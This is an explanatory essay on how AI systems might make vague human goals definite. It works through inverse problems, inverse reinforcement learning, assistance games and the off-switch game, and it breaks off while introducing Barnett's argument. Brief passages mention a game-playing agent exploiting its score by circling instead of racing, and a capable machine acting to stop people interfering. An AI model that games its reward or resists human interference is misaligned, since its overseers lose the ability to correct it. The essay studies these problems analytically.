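# Can AI Systems Define Goals That People Cannot Specify?

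## What makes a goal ill-posed

People often want help with something they cannot describe. A couple tells an architect that they want a house that feels right, and a student asks a tutor what to study. A human adviser asks questions, guesses and revises. AI systems now receive similar requests, and to act on them they need a goal definite enough to tell a better result from a worse one. A goal is *ill-posed* when no answer exists yet, when several answers fit equally well, or when small changes in how or when one asks change the answer. The term comes from mathematics, where researchers have worked on ill-posed problems for over a century. Their methods are a good but limited guide to the human case.

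Mara, a hypothetical insurance worker who has handled claims for eleven years, asks an AI system to help her find work she will be happier in. When it asks what she means by "happier", she cannot say. She can tell it that she likes her colleagues, dreads Mondays, and turned down a promotion last year. The system could search thousands of openings and draft her applications in an afternoon, but it has no rule for ranking the openings.

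### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in a 1902 paper on the equations of physics. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), Hadamard at first required only that a solution exist and be unique. He later stressed a third condition, that small changes in the data must not cause large changes in the solution, because he considered a solution without this property not really a solution in the physical sense.

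Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, give the modern version. Someone has a measurement y, knows the process A that produced it from an unknown u, and wants u back:

y = Au + n

where n is noise. The problem is well-posed if at least one u solves it (existence), at most one does (uniqueness), and the solution changes continuously with the data (stability). If any of these fails, the problem is ill-posed. Blurring a photograph is easy; recovering the sharp picture from the blurred one is an inverse problem, and a hard one. A CT scanner faces the same task, since it measures how much X-rays fade on their way through the body and must work back to the tissue they met.

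Stability is the least obvious of the three. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, illustrate it with the slope of a curve. Adding a ripple δ sin(2πkx), with height δ and k waves per unit of length, changes the slope by as much as 2πkδ. If the ripple has a height of 0.01 and 100 waves per unit of length, the error is too small to notice on the graph but changes the slope by up to about 6.3.

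Mara's goal can fail all three conditions. She would like more money, shorter hours, no manager and a steady salary, and perhaps no job within her reach offers all four. That is an ordinary failure of existence, in which the readings contradict one another. A worse kind occurs if she has never settled whether absorbing work matters more to her than free evenings, because then nothing about her yet makes one job the right answer.

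Uniqueness fails because the evidence fits too many goals. She may have refused the promotion because she dislikes managing people, or to protect her evenings, or out of loyalty to her team, or because she was afraid of failing. Each explanation points to a different job. Asking her to state the goal only partly helps, because one word can cover several goals. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached 25%. But some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. The answers averaged about forty words, and two people who independently coded a sample agreed only moderately, which shows that short answers can be read in different ways and means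 the 49% is approximate.

Mara's preferences may not be stable. She might describe one ideal job on a Sunday night and another on a Friday afternoon. She might rank openings one way when asked what she wants to escape and another way when asked what she would miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that preferences vary with context. If her ranking changes with the day of the week, the system has mostly measured the day's effect on her answers.

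A task can also be ill-posed because the world lacks the categories it assumes. For example, a factory worker might sort objects into two bins, one for blue eggs, which are furry and slightly soft, and one for red cubes, which are smooth and hard. An occasional purple egg does no harm, because the worker can put it with the objects it most resembles. But if the objects varied continuously from one extreme to the other, any shade of purple the worker chose as a cut-off would be arbitrary, and people could no longer infer much about an object's fur or hardness from its bin. The instruction to sort the objects into two kinds would no longer make sense.

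Mara's request makes sense only if jobs differ lastingly in how happy they would make her. They may, but if her mood depends mostly on how she sleeps or which colleagues she happens to sit near, no opening would make her reliably happier than the others, and a better ranking method won't help. It would then be sensible to go back to the reason she asked.

### Unstated goals and unformed goals

An *unstated* goal is one that a person has but has not put into words. Mara may know that she will not move away from her father's town, for example, but not have mentioned it. An *unformed* goal is one that the person has not yet settled and so cannot fully state. Mara may never have decided whether she wants work that absorbs her or work she can leave at five o'clock.

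A clarifying question, the usual remedy, works when a user has an intent but hasn't stated it, and fails when the intent is still unformed. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft feels wrong, and the user suggests "maybe a unique tone". The user can't answer when the model asks what type of tone, because with an unformed intent, in the paper's words, "there is nothing to surface". The next draft is too intimate and its revision too distant. After several more turns, the user realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

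The user may have had the preference all along and merely needed examples to recognise it. Kim and colleagues assume something similar in their formal model, where simulated users are already disposed towards particular refinements and the assistant can only bring these out. They concede that real users may start with no direction and construct what they want entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over what forms. A disposition to accept something on seeing it is less than a goal but more than nothing, so the line between unstated and unformed goals is blurred in places, though there are clear cases on both sides.

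*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews what 198 papers on interactive AI systems presume about the details a user leaves out, and makes a finer distinction between three kinds of gap. A gap is "underexpressed", and the goal unstated, when the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. A gap is "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice will do, as when Mara does not care which job board the system searches first, and it needs no inquiry. A gap is "indeterminate", and the goal unformed, when the user would accept some options and reject others but forms the missing condition only on seeing the alternatives.

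Leaving things open in this way is not a character flaw, because intentions are normally partial. People commit to an end and fill in the plan as they go, a point Ram and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Indeterminate and underconstrained gaps together made up a large part of what they found. However, they coded the assumptions designers built into each system, because a paper about a system does not reveal what its users had in mind. Their review therefore cannot show how often people's goals are unformed.

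### What regularisation adds

Mathematicians solve ill-posed inverse problems routinely, so the mere fact that Mara's goal is ill-posed is no reason to turn her away. Their method is *regularisation*: they replace the problem with a nearby well-posed one, using assumptions that the data do not contain. The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) describe two moves. Where no solution exists, widen what counts as one. Where several exist, use additional information to select one. Schönlieb and Shumaylov give the standard recipe, which is to choose the u that makes the following sum as small as possible:

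‖Au − y‖² + αR(u)

The first term measures how poorly a candidate u fits the data. The second, R(u), penalises candidates that the mathematician considers unrealistic, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

The picture recovered from a blurred photograph depends on the choice of R. If R penalises steep changes in brightness, as in classical Tikhonov regularisation, the recovered picture cannot contain a sharp edge, even if the scene had one. If R penalises total variation, roughly the sum of all the rises and falls in brightness, it preserves edges and removes speckle. Fitting the data cannot determine which picture is right. *Bayesian inference for inverse problems* shows three different input signals whose blurred outputs are practically indistinguishable.

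The same thing happens to Mara. Suppose she scores a job by multiplying its interest rating by one weight and its free-time rating by another, then adding the results. The system has to recover the weights from her scores. In the jobs she has held, the two ratings happened to be equal. She gave 30 points to a job that rated 3 on both, and 60 to a job that rated 6 on both. From either score, the system can work out only that the weights add up to 10, which is true of infinitely many pairs.

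A rule that minimizes the sum of squares gives interest and free time a weight of 5 each. A rule that minimizes the number of considerations gives one of them a weight of 10 and the other 0. If one job rates 9 for interest and 3 for free time, and a second rates 4 and 9, the second scores higher with equal weights, 65 to 60, but the first scores higher with all the weight on interest, 90 to 40. Both rules perfectly fit everything she has told the system, but they can lead to different jobs.

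More evidence of the same kind would not help. Schönlieb and Shumaylov state a theorem for a simple class of problems that as the noise and α both shrink to zero in the right way, the regularised answer approaches the solution with the lowest R among all those that fit the perfect data. So when more than one solution fits, the assumption determines which is chosen, even if the data are flawless. A different kind of evidence might help, such as asking Mara directly about a fascinating job with long hours. If her goal is merely unstated, her answer resolves the ambiguity. If it is unformed, she may answer anyway, and the question may have created the preference it was supposed to measure.

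The mathematical analogy fails here because an unformed goal has no original to compare an answer with. When a blurred photograph is restored, a regularised answer is good to the extent that it comes close to the sharp scene that was photographed. Errors still occur when there is an original, but they can be checked against it. Schönlieb and Shumaylov show a CT reconstruction, from X-rays taken over a limited range of angles, in which a neural network scored better on standard measures of image quality and still hallucinated structure that was not in the patient's body.

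When an AI makes a goal definite, it matters what the AI adds and who authorized it. In imaging, an engineer chooses R and can defend the choice to colleagues. If a system ranks interest above free time without telling Mara, it is much less clear who made that choice for her. Ram and colleagues found that in most of the systems they reviewed, user and system shape the intent together, but few systems record who contributed what. They warn that users may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

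An addition to a person's goal need not be an imposition. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, argues that people can rationally make an end more concrete before they act on it. Their other ends can guide how they do this, and the difficulty is to avoid making arbitrary choices. For example, Mara's wish to stay near her father already counts against some ways of specifying "happier", though it may not narrow them to one.

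### Which goal the numbers stand for

Engineers often write a definite goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a system that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

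One response is to infer the numbers from a person instead of writing them down. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour, and *inverse reinforcement learning* as the mapping back. This inverse problem is ill-posed because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, a reward function that gives everything zero. Under that function nothing is better than anything else, so whatever Mara does is optimal, and the function fits her entire career without showing what she wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the ambiguity persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

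A further question is what the numbers should measure. Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI could align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These would soon lead to different results for Mara. If she types "find me something that pays more", a system that follows her *instructions* sends her every better-paid opening in the country, while one that follows her *intentions* leaves out the jobs she obviously did not mean.

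*Preferences* on Gabriel's list are either revealed or informed. Her revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, and eleven years at the same desk suggest that she prefers the desk. Gabriel objects that people adapt to what they have and may want less than they could, so behaviour is a poor guide to what they really want. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, such as what a nurse's night shift is like. To find those, the system needs a standard for correcting the preferences it observes.

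Her *interests* are what is objectively good for her, such as health, security, friends, and perhaps the pension she would lose by leaving. *Values* are what she or her society thinks ought to be done, which might include a duty to stay near her father. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can represent any of these. Writing down a reward function therefore does not settle which of them the system serves.

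In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) sorts the difficulties into three specification problems, as part of a broader argument against treating alignment as something to solve once and for all. The *normative* problem is deciding what the target should be, for instance whether the system should serve Mara's preferences or her interests. The *epistemic* problem is finding out what she actually wants and what would follow from acting on it. The *dynamic* problem arises when the target changes over time, perhaps because of the system's own suggestions.

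Großmann also warns that the word "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Almost any bad result can therefore be called "unintended" afterwards. If Mara takes a teaching job and hates it, someone can always say that the system missed what she really meant. Großmann proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance. This is good advice for unstated goals, but it is hard to follow for unformed ones because there is not yet a complete target to fix.

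### Five views

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what an AI should do with a request like Mara's. Five views stand out:

- An AI can infer people's goals from what they do, if it makes suitable assumptions about how their behaviour relates to their goals.
- Language models have already learned a great deal about what people value from the text people write, and can use it to fill in what a request leaves out.
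- People form their goals in conversation, and an AI can help by offering questions, drafts and options for them to react to.
- An AI should work out what people would want with more knowledge, time and reflection, and let that guide it.
- People should settle their goals themselves, and one argument for this starts from the claim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which makes preferences useful evidence about those things and a poor target in their own right.

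## The view that an AI can infer goals from what people do

Mara cannot say what would make her happier, but over eleven years she has stayed at one desk, turned down a promotion and kept dreading Mondays. Perhaps an AI could infer her goal from a record like this. Economists and computer scientists have developed a precise method for doing so, and in some settings it works very well. But using it requires knowing which of her choices were mistakes, and the record does not show which ones were.

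### Machines that begin uncertain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates the proposal of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. AI researchers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and left it to find the means. Russell considers this unworkable outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective may take steps to stop anyone interfering. He proposes three principles instead:

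- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The third principle calls for inverse reinforcement learning, the route from behaviour back to goals, which Andrew Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. Economists had long worked on nearly the same problem under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions and show that they arrived at closely related equations. In a common version, a person takes action a with probability

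P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/σ)

Here Q(a) is everything the person expects to gain from the action, now and later, and σ is the amount of noise in their choices. The sum runs over all available actions. When σ is small the person nearly always picks the best action, and when it is large they pick almost at random. An algorithm tries different reward functions, computes how a person with each one would behave, and keeps the one that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

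An early system of this kind learned from the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes left out of its training data. Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

Inferring people's goals can be more useful than copying their behaviour, because goals carry over to new circumstances where habits may not. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A program that had learned by imitation failed completely, while one that had recovered the reward function developed a new way of crawling. Economists rely on the same advantage. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its history contains little evidence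 of what a lower tax would do. Researchers inferred what Danish car owners want from their choices under the high tax, and used the result to predict their behaviour under other taxes. Likewise, Mara's record at an insurance company is useful only if it reveals something that also holds for jobs she has never had.

### A game with a hidden goal

In plain inverse reinforcement learning, the AI only watches a person act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this, using the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee. A careless design would have the robot adopt the person's reward function and try to get coffee for itself, but this is easy to fix. The harder problem is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps, show the robot where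 the spare coffee is and let it try.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. It has a set of situations the world can be in, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the world, and a set of possible goals. At the start, one goal, θ, is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. In every round both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the hidden goal. This shared reward gives the person an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, so a designer doesn't have to add either one.

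In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each would be worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make ninety more staples, worth 45.90, and if it sees one of each, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.10 later.

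Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5, so a robot that didn't realize she was teaching would misjudge θ. In their simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn goals, the robot learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. Later researchers have made the games much larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one in the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan and has to allow for about 10^400 possible goals.

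### Why uncertainty gives an AI a reason to ask

An AI that is certain of its objective has no reason to consult anyone about it. An uncertain AI that can never learn more has no reason to either, because it may as well act on the average of the goals it considers possible. Russell notes that uncertainty starts to matter once the AI can get more evidence.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple case in which an AI can take an action, drop it, or propose it and let the person decide. Suppose a system has found a job for Mara and could accept it in her name. It estimates a 60% chance that the job would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Accepting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If the system proposes the job and Mara accepts only when it is good for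 her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Proposing the job is therefore worth 4 more than the best alternative, even though the system already estimated that the job was probably good for her.

They prove that this holds generally. If the person decides rationally, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The result follows the same logic as a standard theorem in decision theory, which says that free information never has negative expected value.

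However, the argument depends on Mara being a good judge. If she gives the right answer with probability q, asking her is worth 10q − 4, which exceeds 2 only if q is above 0.6. If she tossed a coin, the system would do better to accept the job without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example, in which an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They say that an AI's reason to defer comes from its uncertainty about what the person wants and its assumption that the person chooses effectively in line with those wants.

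Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to assistants built on language models. Their program lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the likely answers to a question, estimates how much better it could serve the user after hearing them, and subtracts a penalty for interrupting the user. It asks the question only if doing so scores better than acting immediately. On a benchmark of household tasks, the program satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. General-purpose reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

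These are good results for unstated goals. But in the experiments, a second language model played the user, and the researchers had told it what the user wanted, so there was always a goal for the program to find.

### Allowing for weakness and ignorance

Human errors are often systematic. Someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit makes the same regretted choice thousands of times, and a method that treats mistakes as random will infer that they want to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) tries to avoid this problem by inferring a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together.

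The weakness they modelled is time-inconsistency. They assume that people multiply the value of a reward that is d days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person chooses the $110, which feels like $3.44 against $3.23 for the $100. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100.

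Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such reversals from people who do not. Alice, a simulated character, sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The researchers' program computes how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, degree of discounting, self-knowledge and noise are, given the route. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

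Beliefs make goals harder to infer. If a noodle shop on Beth's route turns out to be closed, she may have gone that way for noodles, thinking the shop was open, rather than to avoid doughnuts. The program allows for both explanations.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program with people. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and usually went to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of one like Beth's. In another experiment, participants without this background explained the walks in their own words, 31 for the first walk and 40 for the second. Their three most common types of explanation were also the program's top three. False beliefs and plain preferences now ranked above temptation for both the people and the program.

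The most interesting comparison involved a walker who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without time-inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. The similarity of these figures is limited support for the program, because the share of people who hold an opinion differs from one judge's confidence in it. The margin of error was also 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Still, about half thought the walker preferred the option chosen less often, so people clearly do not just count choices.

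### The easy goal inference problem

So far, better models of people have led to better inferences. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a thought experiment to show what this progress leaves unsolved. Imagine that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what Mara would do after any possible series of experiences. The table covers what she would do if the insurer closed, if a friend offered her work in a bakery, or if she won the lottery. The task is to find any reasonable account of what she wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considered it far from solved.

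The table predicts everything Mara will do, but an AI that merely copied it would procrastinate exactly as she does. To help her do better, the AI has to treat some of her behaviour as showing what she wants and the rest as error, so the goals it infers depend mostly on its model of her errors. Models are usually improved by checking their predictions, but that doesn't help here because the table's predictions are already complete. Asking what her brain is optimising wouldn't help either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what she wants help with.

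Christiano accepts that simple models of human error are good enough in narrow domains such as driving. He doubts they are adequate for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions are far from optimal and an AI would be most useful if it could improve on them.

More data does resolve one well-known ambiguity. Suppose everyone who finishes a course gets a certificate, and everyone with the certificate then gets a pay rise. When Mara takes the course, an observer cannot tell whether she values the certificate or the money. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the general problem: a reward can move to an earlier or later step without changing what a person does in a given environment. If the certificate stopped leading to a pay rise, Mara would still have a reason to take the course if she valued the certificate, but not if she valued only the money.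 According to Rawat and Rust, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant.

That solution assumes that the person pursues their rewards competently in both environments. If Mara keeps taking courses after the pay rises stop, she may value certificates, or she may not have noticed the change.

### Cake or salad

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how serious this problem is. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including intelligence, laziness and bias. The person's *policy*, π = p(R), is what they do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

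A lunch counter is enough to show the difficulty. A customer picks cake over salad 80% of the time. Suppose that her choices follow the rule

P(cake) = 1/(1 + exp(−bR))

where R is how much more she values cake than salad, and b describes her planner: how strongly her choices follow her values, and in which direction. Since she picks cake four times as often as salad, exp(bR) = 4, and so bR = ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer can record a thousand more lunches and will only learn this product more precisely. Several very different accounts fit:

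| Account of the customer | b | R | Chance of cake | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake a lot and chooses rather carelessly | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | Cake |
| Likes cake a little and chooses more carefully | 2 | 0.69 | 80% | Cake |
| Prefers salad and tends to pick what she values less | −1 | −1.39 | 80% | Salad |
| Values both equally and picks cake from habit | none | 0 | 80% | Either |

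The habit account requires a different planner, because the rule above would pick cake 50% of the time if R were zero. The new planner picks cake 80% of the time, whatever the value of R.

Negative values of b should be allowed, even though hardly anyone aims at what they like less. A negative b crudely describes a customer who means to eat salad but gives in to cake four days out of five. Such a customer is ordinary and resembles Alice outside the doughnut shop.

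Changing the prices would not settle the matter. Suppose the customer chooses each option half the time when cake costs $2 more than salad. On the ordinary reading, cake is worth $2 more to her than salad. On the reversed reading, she values salad more and would rather have less money. The reversed reading is silly because people like money, but her choices don't show this, since they fit both readings equally well.

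Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem extends this to every case. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Drawing on earlier work, they add that whatever an AI does in response, its loss under some goal will be at least half the largest possible loss.

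### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Regularisation selects one answer when many fit the data, and a natural rule is to prefer the simplest. However, the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that the simplest combination of planner and reward cannot be relied on to be the right one.

Suppose that the customer eats cake from Monday to Thursday and salad on Friday. Here are three absurd accounts of her:

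- She wants nothing, and acts purely from habit.
- She wants cake on exactly those four days and salad on Friday, and always takes what she wants most at that moment.
- She wants the opposite on each day, and always takes what she wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any account that fits the customer can be turned into her policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd account is the policy plus a short instruction, such as "set the reward to zero", which makes it about as simple as any account that fits can be.

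In a sensible account, she might enjoy cake, worry about her health, weaken under stress and have an easier day on Fridays, and the account would have to specify how much each of these matters. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make it more complex than the absurd accounts. They present this as a conjecture, partly because nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible account, and also reverse the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few characters. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

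Both results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. A language could be designed to make the sensible account the shortest, but its designer would then have built the answer into it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make simplicity enough to identify the sensible account either.

Any engineer would reject the absurd accounts, but the reasons for doing so are not in the data. They depend on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption* about what counts as the person's goal and what counts as their error. A wrong normative assumption is unusually hard to detect because all the accounts of the customer predict the same lunches. A mistaken theory in physics, by contrast, usually makes a false prediction eventually.

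They do not conclude that the project is hopeless. It is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random noise, and too weak to assume only that the truth is simple, but many other assumptions lie between these two. A few modest ones might be enough to infer people's goals from the data. The obvious replies to the theorem are best read as suggestions for those assumptions.

### People already agree about one another's goals

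People constantly infer one another's goals and often reach the same conclusion. When a man runs after a departing bus, onlookers will generally agree that he wants to catch it. If people can do this, the theorem may seem to have little practical importance.

But the theorem applies to people as well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people succeed at inferring each other's goals because they share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An AI could adopt the same assumptions, and it should in the case of the man chasing the bus. But if it does, the reply assumes that whatever most people regard as an error is an error.

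That is much less secure in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling. People in that study disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The participants who watched someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once were also almost evenly divided, even though the cartoon showed only three walks. After watching the same eleven years, Mara's sister might say that Mara has stayed at the insurer out of fear, while her oldest colleague might say that she is happier there than she admits.

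### Known biases can be modelled

Psychologists have catalogued many errors that people make, so perhaps an AI can correct for them one by one. Evans and colleagues showed that this is feasible for at least one bias. Their program's conclusions were more plausible than those of a model that allowed only for random errors.

Their program can infer from a route that someone probably discounts the future steeply, but not that steep discounting is a mistake. The researchers assumed that when they defined a person's preference as the value of each option before discounting. In effect, they sided with the Alice who planned the walk over the Alice who smelled the doughnuts. Most people would probably do the same, but someone who always resists the doughnuts and regrets it at seventy might reasonably complain that their planning self had too much influence.

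It is also difficult to say how large a bias is. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that to correct for this effect, one would have to know why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in the particular person. They find promise in a more flexible approach that starts from a nearly rational planner and lets the data adjust it, but this approach assumes that people are nearly rational to begin with.

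Economists face the same trade-off between goals and beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about their chances from where they aim their serves. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that the servers wanted to win the game. To infer goals instead, economists commonly assume that people's beliefs about the future are accurate. They also commonly fix the value of one option in advance. In a study of readers of serial fiction, for example, researchers set the value of giving up on a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while getting the rewards wrong.

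In tennis, an AI system can reasonably assume it knows the player's goal. With Mara, it can't safely assume either her goals or her beliefs. If she wrongly believes that nobody over forty gets hired elsewhere, staying in her job is weak evidence that she likes the work. It is much stronger evidence if her beliefs are accurate. The system would need to know either her goals or her beliefs to infer the other.

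### Looking inside

If behaviour is not enough to infer a person's goals, perhaps an AI could examine how the person decides what to do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls when her opponent bets with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. These opposite goals lead to the same move.

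If the player were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates the player's chances from the cards or from the opponent's manner. This would reveal more than watching the player play, but it works only if a variable with a name like "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests. Brains have no such labels, and anyone adding them would already need some idea of which processes are desires and which are beliefs.

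### People can simply be asked

The most natural reply is that, instead of guessing, the system can ask the lunch customer whether she likes cake. Assistance games encourage such questions, and asking works well in ordinary life.

In the formal model, though, answering a question is also behaviour. Christiano's table already contains the reply Mara would give to every question, and the theorem covers those replies along with everything else she does. "I love cake" is evidence that the customer loves cake only if her statements report her goals. That requires her to be sincere, to know what she wants, and to mean by her words what the system takes them to mean. These are normative assumptions too, since they determine whether words or actions count when someone says one thing and does another.

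The assumption is easy to miss because designers often build it in as a technical detail. The program of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues contains a model of the user that predicts what someone with a given intent would answer, and it uses this model to infer the intent from the answer. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks people for demonstrations focused on features of a task that they may have neglected. Its designers set the robot to treat people as highly rational about those features because it had explicitly asked them to pay attention. This assumption about how people respond to requests will usually be reasonable, but the robot did not learn it from them.

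People's statements about themselves are also less consistent than this assumption requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Suppose Mara says she wants challenging work when the system asks first about boredom, but a quiet life when it asks first about stress. The system could treat one answer as the truth and the other as noise, but her answers alone give it no reason to prefer either one.

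It still makes sense to ask people what they want. Of the normative assumptions considered here, people would most readily accept that they can generally report what they want, and they can object when a system gets them wrong. This assumption is often close to the truth for unstated goals. Mara, for example, knows that she will not leave her father's town, and a system could learn this by asking her one question.

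The basic assistance game assumes that the person's goals are already formed. Chance draws θ before the first move, and the person sees it. Russell mentions versions for people who do not know their own preferences. In one such model, the person learns how good each option is by trying it, but each option's average payoff is fixed from the start. If Mara has never settled whether she wants absorbing work or free evenings, there may be no θ for her or the system to discover. A system built on these models would treat her hesitation as missing information and keep asking until she gave it an answer.

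## The view that language models already know what people value

In novels, advice columns and complaints about work, people constantly write down the assumptions about goals and mistakes that Mara's behaviour cannot supply. A *language model*, which is trained to predict text using an enormous amount of it, may already have learned them. If so, anyone can ask the model what people value instead of spelling it out or inferring it from their routes to work.

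### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made this case in 2023. He argued that some well-known AI pessimists, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should become a little less pessimistic. Both had written for years about how hard it is to tell a machine what one wants. In a story of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a building she needs to escape, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The wisher also wanted her alive and unburned but didn't say so. Soares liked the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its only goal is to fill the cauldron. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit human intentions poorly.

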